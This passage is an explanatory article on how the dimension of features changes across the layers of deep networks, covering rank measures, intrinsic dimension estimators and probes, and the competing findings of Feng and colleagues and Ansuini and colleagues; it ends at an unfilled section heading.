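# How the dimension of features changes across the layers of a deep network, and what is lost about the input

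## Layers, features and the ways to count their dimensions

A deep neural network applies many simpler functions, called layers, one after another. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers and outputs a new one. The vector a layer outputs for an input is called that input's features, or representation, at that layer, and each entry corresponds to one unit of the layer. A network that classifies photographs turns each photograph into a series of these vectors and uses the last one to determine the class.

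In many trained networks, the features of the later layers vary along far fewer directions than the layers have units. The last hidden layer of the image classifier VGG-16 has 4,096 units, but *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimated that about 18 coordinates are enough to locate the features that layer produces for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Researchers disagree about how this number changes from layer to layer and what happens to information about the input when it falls. Part of the disagreement comes from how they count dimensions. "Effective dimension" is a general name for any measure of how many directions a layer's features vary along, and different measures can give very different values for the same features.

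### What a layer does

A standard layer computes

$$h_\ell = \phi(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector from the layer before. The weight matrix $W_\ell$ forms weighted sums of its entries, the bias $b_\ell$ shifts those sums, and the activation function $\phi$ bends each of them separately. Training sets the numbers in $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. A common choice of $\phi$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

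Two of these steps, the weight matrix and the ReLU, can map different inputs to the same output. A weight matrix with the single row (1, 1) adds the two entries of its input, so it maps both (3, 1) and (1, 3) to 4, and moving the input along the direction (1, −1) never changes the output. The directions that a weight matrix maps to zero, or nearly to zero, make up its null space, and a matrix with fewer rows than columns always has such directions. The ReLU merges inputs by setting negative values to 0, so −1 and −5 both become 0. The bias doesn't merge any inputs, because subtracting it undoes the shift.

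Many networks add a residual connection, which carries a copy of the input around the layer and adds it to the result:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F(h_{\ell-1}).$$

If $F$ maps a difference between two inputs to zero, the copy still carries that difference. $F$ can also cancel part of the copy, so the difference can still be lost, but this is much less likely than it would be without the copy. ResNets, a family of image classifiers, and transformers, the networks behind language models, both use residual connections. A transformer layer produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of one), and its attention mechanism mixes in information from other positions. Researchers often represent each text as a single point by taking the vector of its last token, which depends on everything before it. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*,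 did this for 10,000 passages and three language models.

### The cloud and its spectrum

Run $N$ inputs through the network, and a layer with $n$ units yields $N$ points in $n$-dimensional space. The shape of this cloud is what the measures of dimension describe. Most of them start from its covariance matrix,

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top,$$

with $\bar h$ the mean of the features. The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions through the centre of the cloud, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along them. One can also stack the centred features as the rows of a matrix $H$ and take its singular values $\sigma_k$. The two spectra hold the same information, since $\sigma_k^2 = N\lambda_k$, but one is the square of the other up to scale, and that square causes a surprising amount of confusion below. The sample matters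 too: $N$ centred points can spread along at most $N-1$ directions, so a small sample puts a ceiling on every count.

Suppose a layer has 100 units, and the covariance matrix of its activations has the eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, with zeros for the other 95. The total variance is 16, and half of it lies along a single direction. The usual formulas for the number of dimensions give values from 1.34 to 5.

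The plainest count is the rank, the number of eigenvalues that differ from zero. It is useless on real data. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that even slight random noise gives almost any matrix full rank, and that the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic is already large enough to matter. Researchers therefore use the **numerical rank**, the number of singular values above a set fraction $\epsilon$ of the largest:

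$$\mathrm{rank}_\epsilon(A) = \#\{k : \sigma_k \ge \epsilon\,\sigma_1\}.$$

In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues apply it to the covariance matrix with $\epsilon = 0.001$. In the example, this gives a cut-off of 0.008, which all five eigenvalues exceed, so the numerical rank is 5. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the cut-off would be 1.6 and the rank 3. There is no principled way to choose the fraction. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024) calls the threshold essentially arbitrary and says it should be reported with every result. One should also state which matrix the threshold applies to, because a threshold of 0.001 on the covariance matrix is equivalent to one of about 0.03 on the centred feature matrix.

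The **effective rank** does without a cut-off. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, turn the spectrum into shares that add up to one and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

For the example's covariance matrix, the shares $p_k = \lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Their entropy is 1.30, and the effective rank is 3.67. The effective rank equals the ordinary rank when all nonzero eigenvalues are equal and falls towards 1 as one of them comes to dominate. Roy and Vetterli also interpret it using an older theorem by L. L. Campbell. If we draw $R$ independent vectors from a distribution with this covariance and multiply one component from each, such products are in general made up of $5^R$ terms, but for large $R$ about $3.67^R$ of those terms are enough to approximate them almost perfectly.

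Their definition works for any matrix, so one can also apply it directly to the singular values of $H$. The square root evens out the spectrum, which gives the example an effective rank of 4.59. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a comparison of the layers of video and multimodal models, reports both versions. Its singular-value version, RankMe, also does not centre the features, so a large mean that all features share counts as one more direction, often the dominant one.

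The **participation ratio** comes from physics and is common in neuroscience. It divides the squared sum of the covariance eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{256}{86} = 2.98.$$

The reciprocal of the participation ratio, 0.34, is the chance that two units of variance picked at random lie along the same direction. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) describes the participation ratio as the rank, reduced according to how uneven the nonzero eigenvalues are. If the $r$ nonzero eigenvalues have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, then $\mathrm{PR} = r/(1+s^2/\mu^2)$, which here is 5/1.68. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank when both use the same shares. The two are equal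 when all nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

The **stable rank** compares the whole spectrum with its largest member:

$$\mathrm{srank}(A) = \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\|A\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank lies between 1 and the rank. It changes continuously with the matrix, whereas the rank jumps, as Tropp (2015) notes in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*. For the centred feature matrix, the squared singular values are proportional to 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the stable rank is 16/8 = 2. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) applies the same formula to the covariance matrix instead, which squares the eigenvalues and gives 86/64 ≈ 1.34 for the same point cloud.

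The names don't reliably show which measure a paper uses. *Differential Functionalism* calls the participation ratio "effective rank", and *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists "numerical rank" as another name for the stable rank. Anyone comparing figures from different papers has to compare the formulas first.

The measures respond differently to two changes in the example. The middle column of results below shows the effect of raising the first eigenvalue from 8 to 80. The last column shows the effect of keeping the original five eigenvalues and adding twenty weak directions with a variance of 0.1 each.

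| Measure | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | First eigenvalue raised to 80 | Twenty directions of 0.1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank of the covariance matrix ($\epsilon$ = 0.001) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Effective rank (covariance shares) | 3.67 | 1.51 | 6.28 |
| Participation ratio | 2.98 | 1.21 | 3.76 |
| Stable rank of the centred feature matrix | 2.00 | 1.10 | 2.25 |
| Stable rank of the covariance matrix | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

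The numerical rank counts only the directions above the threshold, so the weak tail multiplies it by five and the dominant direction doesn't change it. The stable rank does almost the opposite. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports both stable rank and effective rank because stable rank tracks how much one direction dominates, while effective rank tracks how many directions carry some weight in total. The participation ratio falls between the two, since squaring the eigenvalues makes small ones count for little.

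The middle column comes from stretching the cloud along its first axis by a factor of about 3.2. Shrinking that axis again restores the original exactly, so no two points have merged, yet the stretch lowers the effective rank from 3.67 to 1.51. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) makes the general point that an invertible matrix can drastically change the stable rank. A fall in one of these numbers therefore means that variance is spread differently, and does not by itself show that anything has been lost.

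### The rank of the Jacobian

A different approach asks how the features respond to small changes of a single input. Write $f$ for the part of the network from the input up to some layer. Its Jacobian at the input $x$ is the matrix of derivatives

$$J_f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\right),$$

and the rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the features can move when the input moves a little. Feng and colleagues define the rank of the function as the highest value over all inputs, $\mathrm{Rank}(f) = \max_x \mathrm{rank}\,J_f(x)$, and in practice they count singular values above a threshold, as before.

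The Jacobian of a linear layer is its weight matrix, which is the same at every input. Suppose such a layer had produced the example cloud from uncorrelated inputs with variance 1. The covariance of the features would be $WW^\top$, the singular values of $W$ would be the square roots of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the Jacobian would have rank 5. With a ReLU, the Jacobian varies between inputs, because each unit set to zero contributes a row of zeros and different inputs can zero different units.

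The rank of the Jacobian and the rank of the covariance matrix can be very different. For example, a network could send every picture of a cat to one point, every picture of a dog to another, and so on for ten classes. Small changes within a class would then have no effect, so the Jacobian would be zero, but the ten points could still span nine directions, giving the covariance matrix rank nine. Real classifiers approach this state, which researchers call neural collapse, late in training.

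The full Jacobian also takes a lot of memory and time to compute. For parts of ResNet-50, Feng and colleagues estimate that it needs more than 150 gigabytes of graphics memory and several days for a single input. They therefore compute a partial rank from the columns for a small patch of the image, and use the drop in partial rank between neighbouring layers as a lower bound on the drop in full rank.

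### Intrinsic dimension

All the measures based on covariance count straight directions, but a cloud of points can lie on a curved surface. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, whether it is flat or curved. Jazayeri and Ostojic, in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), use a ring as their example. One angle locates any point on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one, but a flat ring takes up two linear dimensions and a warped one takes up three or more.

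A coil in three-dimensional space shows how far linear measures of dimension can exceed intrinsic dimension. If points are spread evenly along a coil with radius 1, ten turns and a height of 2.45, the three eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 0.54, 0.50 and 0.46. The numerical rank is therefore 3 and the participation ratio is 2.99. By linear measures, the points fill the space about as evenly as a ball would. But the coil is a curve, and the distance travelled along it is enough to locate any point, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The Jacobian of the map from that distance to the three coordinates has a single column and rank 1, which gives the same dimension.

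The formal definition looks at how the share of the data inside a small ball grows with its radius. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the share; on a surface it quadruples it. Schulte and Rügamer write this pointwise dimension as

$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

where $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the data distribution within distance $r$ of the point $x$. Nobody can take that limit with a finite sample, so in practice researchers estimate the dimension from the distances between neighbours.

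The estimator that studies of neural networks use most is TwoNN, which Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced. It needs only the distance $r_1$ from each point to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest. Fix $r_2$ and consider the ball of that radius around the point. One other point lies inside it, the nearest neighbour, and if the data have even density at this scale it is equally likely to sit anywhere in the ball. A ball $m$ times smaller in radius has $m^{-d}$ of the volume. The chance that the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $m$ is therefore $m^{-d}$, whatever the density happens to be. (Facco and colleagues reach the same law through the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours.)

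It follows that the logarithm of the ratio has an average of $1/d$. The likelihood of all $N$ ratios $\mu_i = r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}$ has the form $d^N\prod_i \mu_i^{-(d+1)}$, as Ansuini and colleagues write it, and it is greatest at

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \mu_i},$$

the number of points divided by the sum of the logs of the distance ratios. Four points with ratios 1.5, 2, 3 and 6 have logs that add up to 3.99, so the estimate is 4/3.99, or 1.00: a line. Facco and colleagues themselves fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios and discard the largest tenth of them, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers. On 2,500 points from a "Swiss roll", a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, their method gives 2.01.

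The same law explains why large dimensions are hard to measure. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line and 1.41 on a surface, but only 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds. Researchers disagree about how much this underestimation distorts comparisons between layers.

The TwoNN estimate also depends on scale, meaning the distance between neighbouring points. With 10,000 points on the coil, a point's neighbours nearly always lie on the same turn, and the estimate is near 1. With 100 points, they often lie on the next turn up or down, and the estimate rises. If the data are noisy, however, adding points can raise the estimate. Facco and colleagues spread points on a plane and added slight noise in twenty further directions. The estimate stayed near 2 for samples of around 1,000 points but rose for larger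 ones, where neighbours were close enough together for the noise to affect it. They advise computing the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and trusting it where it levels off.

In real networks, methods that count only straight directions give a much higher dimension than methods that allow for curvature. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components (the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix) to cover 90% of the variance, whereas the TwoNN estimate of the dimension was about 18. When they applied TwoNN to artificial Gaussian data with the same covariance, the estimate was a hundred times higher. This is decent evidence that the low value reflects the curved arrangement of the features and is not just a by-product of the estimator.

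### Linear probes and unusual inputs

A count of dimensions leaves open what the features contain. For that, researchers train a linear probe, a linear classifier that receives the features of one layer and predicts some property of the input:

$$\hat y = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}}).$$

Only the probe is trained, while the network's weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that classes become steadily easier to separate linearly with depth.

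A linear probe tests whether a property can be read out linearly, so it can miss a property that is present in another form. For example, if one class fills a disc and the other fills the ring around it, no straight line separates them, even though a point's position determines its class. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a real case in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes did in several languages. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the property it finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that features can hold information left over from earlier processing that nothing later in the network uses.

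The results of a probe depend on the inputs. An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, while an unusual, or out-of-distribution, input comes from a source that the training data did not cover. A strange photograph from the training source is therefore still in-distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates two main cases. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a classifier trained on daylight photographs of animals receives night-time ones. In semantic shift, that relation changes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term for cases where inputs come from classes that training never included.

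Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and then trained new probes on each layer with pictures from ten classes of a related collection, CIFAR-100. Because each probe learns the new labels itself, its accuracy measures what the features still hold about unfamiliar pictures, independently of the network's own output layer.

### What is in dispute

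Researchers disagree about whether the dimension of the features can rise with depth. Feng and colleagues argue that it cannot, since no later layer can restore a direction that an earlier one has flattened. Ansuini and colleagues measured a rise through the early layers of image classifiers, followed by a fall. Schulte and Rügamer accept Feng and colleagues' theorem and argue that the common estimators do not track the true dimension.

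A drop in effective rank does not show whether information about the input has been lost. The effective rank can drop because a null space merges different inputs, which loses information, or because the cloud of features is stretched, as in the table, which loses none.

The last dispute is over whether unusual inputs lose more information than ordinary ones. Classifiers are trained to separate their own classes, not to preserve differences between other classes. In most of Masarczyk and colleagues' experiments, probes for classes absent from training performed best just before the layers where the numerical rank drops, and worse after them. It is far less settled whether compression removes more information from unusual inputs in particular, and whether the same happens in language models.

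## The view that depth can only remove dimensions

Feng and colleagues hold that the number of dimensions can never rise from one layer to the next. Their proof needs only the chain rule and the basic rules of matrix multiplication, so it covers nearly every architecture in use. They also give two reasons to expect the number to fall rather than stay the same, and they looked for this fall in six image classifiers.

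### The chain rule argument

Write $f_k$ for the $k$-th layer and $F_k = f_k \circ \cdots \circ f_1$ for the network from the input up to that layer. The chain rule turns the Jacobian of $F_k$ into a product:

$$J_{F_k}(x) = J_{f_k}\big(F_{k-1}(x)\big)\,J_{F_{k-1}}(x).$$

Repeating the step down to the input leaves one Jacobian per layer, all multiplied together. Now take any two matrices $A$ and $B$. Every output of $AB$ is $A$ applied to some output of $B$. If the outputs of $B$ span three dimensions, the outputs of $AB$ span three at most, even if $A$ has a thousand rows. The exact count is

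$$\mathrm{rank}(AB) = \mathrm{rank}(B) - \dim(\ker A \cap \mathrm{im}\,B),$$

where $\ker A$ is the null space of $A$ and $\mathrm{im}\,B$ is the set of outputs of $B$. The subtracted term is never negative, so

$$\mathrm{Rank}(F_1) \ge \mathrm{Rank}(F_2) \ge \dots \ge \mathrm{Rank}(F_L).$$

Widening a layer from 100 units to 1,000 gives the features more room but no new directions to move in.

The same argument applies to the surface on which the features lie. Suppose $s$ coordinates are enough to locate any input on the surface of possible inputs. The map from those coordinates to the pixels acts as an extra first layer, and its Jacobian has only $s$ columns. No later layer can raise the rank above $s$, so the dimension of the feature surface can't rise either. (Using a different definition of dimension, Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for all Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances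 by at most a bounded factor.) For example, if the inputs lie on a coil, the features lie on a curve at every layer. The network can bend that curve through hundreds of linear dimensions, so the participation ratio can still rise.

The theorem requires each layer to receive its whole input from the layer before, which isn't true inside a residual block. In ResNet-50, some blocks reduce 256 channels to 64 and expand them again, while a copy of the input bypasses these layers. The rank can be low in the middle of such a block and recover at its end, where the network adds the copy back. The theorem therefore applies from block to block, but not to every intermediate vector within a block.

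### Why the rank would fall

The inequalities above allow the dimension to stay the same throughout the network, as it does when every layer is invertible. Feng and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. Their first reason is that common layers have directions in which the input can change without changing the output. If there are $k$ independent directions of this kind along the feature surface at almost every point, the layer removes at least $k$ dimensions. ReLUs and weight matrices with a null space can have such directions, and so can layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales the result. Its output stays the same when the same amount is added to every entry or the whole vector is multiplied by a positive number.

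A matrix reduces the dimension of the features only if its null space contains a direction along the feature surface. A matrix that maps 1,000 units to 500 has a null space of at least 500 dimensions. But if the features lie on a ten-dimensional surface, almost any such matrix preserves all ten dimensions, because a ten-dimensional subspace and a 500-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space generally have no direction in common. A null space is certain to remove dimensions only when the features already fill most of the space.

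Extra width can also make up for what a ReLU removes. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) analyses the feedforward block of a transformer, which expands its input, applies the activation function and contracts the result. With random weights, a ReLU zeroes about half of the hidden units. Doubling the width therefore leaves just enough active units to preserve every input direction, though some only barely. Transformers commonly expand the width by a factor of four, which leaves a comfortable margin.

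The second reason is that a typical matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many matrices compounds the difference. Feng and colleagues model the layer Jacobians as independent random matrices of a fixed size. They state that, for some number $r$, the singular values after the $r$-th shrink exponentially with depth relative to the largest, so the numerical rank falls to $r$ or below.

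The theorem is slightly too general as stated. Random rotations meet its conditions, but a product of rotations is another rotation, so all its singular values equal 1 at any depth. The conclusion follows only if the layers stretch some directions more than others. Feng and colleagues tested a network close to this exception, an untrained convolutional network of 10,000 layers whose initial weights act almost like rotations. The rank still generally declined over the thousand or so layers they examined, though they concede that this kind of initialisation slows the decline.

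### How fast random products collapse

C. M. Newman derived an exact formula for the rate in 1986 for matrices with independent Gaussian entries. *Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices* (Forrester, 2012) restates it and extends it to complex matrices. A Gaussian matrix has no preferred direction, so every layer treats incoming vectors alike on average. If $n$ perpendicular unit vectors pass through one layer of width $n$, the first becomes a vector with $n$ independent Gaussian entries. Only the part of the second output perpendicular to the first adds area, and that part has $n-1$ free entries. In general, the part of the $k$-th output perpendicular to all the earlier ones has $n-k+1$ free entries, so it gets shorter on average as $k$ grows.

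The logarithms of these lengths add up over the layers. The average logarithm of a sum of $m$ squared standard Gaussians is $\ln 2 + \psi(m/2)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. After $L$ layers, the $k$-th singular value therefore satisfies

$$\lim_{L\to\infty}\left(\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1}\right)^{1/L} = \exp\left(\tfrac12\Big[\psi\big(\tfrac{n-k+1}{2}\big) - \psi\big(\tfrac n2\big)\Big]\right).$$

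Feng and colleagues misprint the digamma function $\psi$ as $\Gamma/\Gamma'$ instead of $\Gamma'/\Gamma$. With the misprinted formula, the second singular value at width 2 would grow faster than the largest one.

At width 2, $\psi(1/2) - \psi(1) = -2\ln 2$, and the formula gives 1/2. The second singular value halves relative to the first with every layer, so after 10 layers the ratio is about 0.001. At width 100, the second direction has 99 free entries and the first has 100. The ratio then shrinks by about half a percent per layer, and takes about 1,360 layers to fall to 0.001. The table gives the formula's results for several widths.

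| Width | $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ shrinks per layer to | Layers until $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ is near 0.001 | Layers until half of the directions are below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.943 | 118 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 1,360 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 13,800 | 20 |

The last column barely depends on width. The weakest directions vanish quickly in any random product, while the strongest ones keep similar singular values up to a depth that grows with the width. *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (Hanin and Paouris, 2020) proves bounds that hold at finite depth and width. A large gap between the first two singular values opens once the depth is well above $n \ln n$. When depth and width are both large and the entries have variance $1/n$, the values $\sigma_k^{2/L}$ spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The share of directions above a cut-off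 $\epsilon$ is then about $1 - \epsilon^{2/L}$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this gives 75% after 10 layers, 50% after 20, 24% after 50 and 13% after 100.

This is slower than the exponential fall that Feng and colleagues describe, in which the rank is proportional to $C^L$ for some $C$ below 1. Each ratio $\sigma_k/\sigma_1$ falls exponentially, but the number of directions above a fixed cut-off falls roughly as $1/L$ until few are left. Feng and colleagues report exponential curves for a random test network with 50 layers of 1,000 units. By the formula of Hanin and Paouris, between 165 and 300 directions should still be above the cut-off at the end of that network, depending on whether the cut-off applies to the singular values or to their squares.

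Real networks have hundreds or thousands of units per layer and, according to Everett, around a hundred layers even in the largest models. This process therefore doesn't bring practical networks close to the theoretical limit of a single direction. Losing the weaker half of the directions is much more plausible, at least in a plain network with random weights. Training makes the layers depend on one another, which breaks the independence assumption and could speed up or slow down the loss of dimensions.

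Residual connections change the calculation further, because the Jacobian of a residual block is $I + J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the branch. A direction $v$ disappears only if $Jv = -v$, which means the branch exactly cancels the copy of $v$ carried by the skip connection. This can't happen if the branch shrinks every small change, so such a block loses no rank. Feng and colleagues give essentially this argument themselves.

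### Measurements on ImageNet networks

Feng and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet: two ResNets, two MLP-Mixers (made mainly of fully connected layers that mix information within and between image patches) and two vision transformers. For each layer, they computed the partial rank of the Jacobian for a central patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours. The partial rank can't exceed the patch's 768 input values.

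Their cut-off is the number of singular values times the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, about $1.19\times10^{-7}$. The published pseudo-code applies it to $J^\top J$, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of $J$. In practice, a direction is not counted if the features respond to it less than about 1% as strongly as they do to the direction that affects them most. The pseudo-code also sets the photograph to zero outside the patch before giving it to the network.

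The partial rank falls with depth in all six networks. Other patches gave similar curves for ResNet-50. To check whether shrinking layers were the whole cause, Feng and colleagues removed the downsampling from untrained ResNets, which kept the features of ResNet-50 at 802,816 numbers throughout, and found that the rank still fell.

Residual connections did not prevent the fall in the trained ResNets either. During training, the rank at the 16th layer of ResNet-50 fell from 530 to 119, while the size of the branch's output relative to the block's input rose from 0.51 to 0.96. Feng and colleagues suggest that the branches had grown too strong for the argument about $I + J$ to apply. This is plausible, but the argument depends on how strongly the branch responds to small changes in its input, and the size of its output is only a rough guide to that.

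These measurements suggest that the network becomes less sensitive to arbitrary pixel changes with depth. They do not establish that the feature surface loses dimensions, because most pixel changes turn a natural photograph into something else. If natural images varied in 40 ways around a given photograph, a drop in rank from 530 to 119 could leave all 40 intact. In a second measurement, Feng and colleagues added slight noise to each image, up to 50,000 times, and counted the principal components of the resulting features. The count fell with depth in most of the networks, but the noise also covers all pixel directions, and they warn that the count may greatly overstate the dimension of the surface.

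### How many components the classifier needs

For the last feature layer, Feng and colleagues use a different measure, the **classification dimension**. They project the features onto their first $k$ principal components and pass the result to the network's own final classifier. The classification dimension is the smallest $k$ that keeps 95% of the original accuracy.

| Network | Units in the last feature layer | Components needed | Share |
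|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 131 | 6% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 149 | 29% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 768 | 344 | 45% |
| ResMLP-S24 (MLP-Mixer) | 384 | 196 | 51% |
| GluMixer-24 (MLP-Mixer) | 384 | 199 | 52% |
| ViT-T (transformer) | 192 | 109 | 57% |

The ResNet-50 result is the most striking, since 131 components are enough to tell 1,000 classes apart almost as well as the full set. Three of the six networks need more than half of their components, yet Feng and colleagues call the low-rank structure universal. The measure also leaves out any direction that doesn't affect the classification, however much the features vary along it. Because it covers only the last layer, it can't show whether the dimension fell steadily or rose first and then fell.

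Feng and colleagues also argue that so few dimensions force classes to share them. If $W$ is the weight matrix of the final classifier, the scores of all classes are the entries of $WF(x)$. To test whether the score of class $i$ depends on a few others, they fix its coefficient at −1 and solve

$$\min_{\lambda:\,\lambda_i=-1}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\lambda^\top W F(x))^2\big] + \eta\sum_j|\lambda_j|,$$

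where the second term pushes most coefficients to zero. In ResNet-50, the hamster score is approximately 0.51 times the score for broccoli, plus 0.42 times guinea pig, 0.26 times mousetrap and smaller shares of weasel and Angora rabbit. When they replaced the true hamster score with this combination, the network still recognised 98% of hamster photographs, compared with 100% before. In GluMixer-24, the score for the junco, a small bird, is about −0.92 times the score for triumphal arches.

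Some dependence is unavoidable. The MLP-Mixers compute 1,000 scores from 384 features, so at least 616 scores must be linear combinations of the rest. But linear algebra doesn't require that the scores of a handful of classes, some of them quite unrelated, be enough to predict the score of another.

The evidence for that part is weaker than it looks. The formula averages over all of ImageNet, but the pseudo-code fits each class's coefficients using only photographs of that class. In photographs of juncos, the junco score is probably always high and the arch score always low. A single negative coefficient can then turn one score into the other, even if the two classes have no deeper link.

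Testing a replacement score only on photographs of its own class misses the errors it causes on other classes. In Swin-T, Feng and colleagues replace the photocopier score with 1.083 times the printer score, and the network still recognises 94% of photocopiers, compared with 96% before. But "photocopier" now beats "printer" whenever the printer score is positive, so the network would label photographs of printers as photocopiers. Accuracy over the whole validation set hardly changes because each class makes up only a thousandth of it. The experiment shows that some scores are redundant on photographs of their own class, but not whether they are redundant in general.

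### Later tests

Two studies of small trained networks also found that the dimension of features falls, as in the ImageNet measurements. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) trained plain ReLU networks with 2, 8 and 16 layers on simple reinforcement learning tasks, and the rank of the features fell steadily from the lower layers to the higher ones. *Learning to Compress* (2024) trained networks with three and four layers on synthetic data and handwritten digits, and a local measure of the dimension of the feature surface dropped in every layer late in training. This is consistent with the drop from 530 to 119 in ResNet-50, but it is a change over training time rather than over depth. Neither study used residual connections at a large enough scale to test the principle where it is most in doubt.

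Everett's study addresses residual connections, mostly in untrained networks made of feedforward blocks without attention. It tracks the effective rank of the Jacobian, calculated from the singular values, through 48 blocks of width 256. Without residual connections, the effective rank collapses. With a connection around every fourth block, it repeatedly falls through the blocks and recovers wherever a connection adds back a copy of its input. This recovery does not contradict the theorem, since the copy bypasses the layers in between.

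How much rank survives depends on the size of the branch relative to the copy, which is controlled by the position of the normalisation layers. Most current transformers normalise only the input to each branch. The running sum then grows with depth while each branch adds a similar amount, so later blocks change the sum less and less, and Everett finds that the effective rank levels off. The original transformer normalised the sum after every block, so each block keeps the same relative strength and the effective rank falls towards zero. When Everett trained both designs on CIFAR-10, the networks that normalised only the branch inputs trained successfully at every depth and weight scale tested. The networks that normalised the sum fell to roughly chance accuracy where the initial effective rank had dropped to 1–2% of the width.

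Everett notes that residual connections with small branches completely prevent rank loss in Feng and colleagues' framework, which uses exact rank, but that effective rank still declines a little in every block. A drawback is that, in the design where rank levels off, the deep blocks preserve it because they barely change their input. In trained language models of this kind, one can often remove a single deep layer with little loss of performance.

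## The view that networks expand dimensions before they reduce them

Feng and colleagues measured how features respond to changes in pixels and found that dimension only falls across the layers. But studies that estimate the intrinsic dimension of the features of real images usually find that the estimate rises through the early layers of an image classifier and falls through the later ones. Researchers who think this rise is real believe that the network first spreads out the many ways in which images vary, then keeps the few needed for its task.

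### The hump in image classifiers

The broadest evidence comes from Ansuini and colleagues, who applied the TwoNN estimator to 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet (an early classifier with eight layers), eight versions of VGG, and five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. They took 500 photographs from each of seven categories (koalas, butterflies and five breeds of dog), estimated the dimension for each category separately and averaged the results. They made these estimates at the pooling layers (which shrink the image grid), at the fully connected layers, and after each ResNet block.

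In all 14 networks, the dimension rose to a peak or plateau and then fell. In the VGGs and ResNets, the peak lay between 100 and 120 and came 20% to 40% of the way through the network. AlexNet has a flatter hump. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, repeated the AlexNet measurement with the same seven categories and closely reproduced the earlier curve:

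| AlexNet layer | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 30 |
| First pooling layer | 69 |
| Second pooling layer | 65 |
| Third pooling layer | 39 |
| First fully connected layer | 28 |
| Second fully connected layer | 22 |
| Output | 17 |

The number of units in each layer doesn't explain why the dimension rises and then falls. In VGG-16, the number of units grows from 150,528 at the input to 802,816 at the first pooling layer and then shrinks, but the dimension keeps rising for a while after the layers start to shrink.

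The low dimension estimates for the last layers are more reliable than the peak estimate. Ansuini and colleagues retrained the last layers of a VGG-16 on 1,440 computer-generated images of 40 objects and repeated the estimate on smaller and smaller samples. The estimates for the last layers hardly changed. The peak is less certain because it is well above 20, where TwoNN gives only a lower bound.

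At the output, the dimension was often around ten. Ansuini and colleagues expected this, because ten yes-or-no coordinates can distinguish 1,024 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. The argument is loose because features are real numbers, and a linear classifier can separate 1,000 points on a circle, which spans only two dimensions. The argument is also about differences between categories, while the measured dimension describes variation within one category.

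### Untrained networks, shuffled labels and brightness

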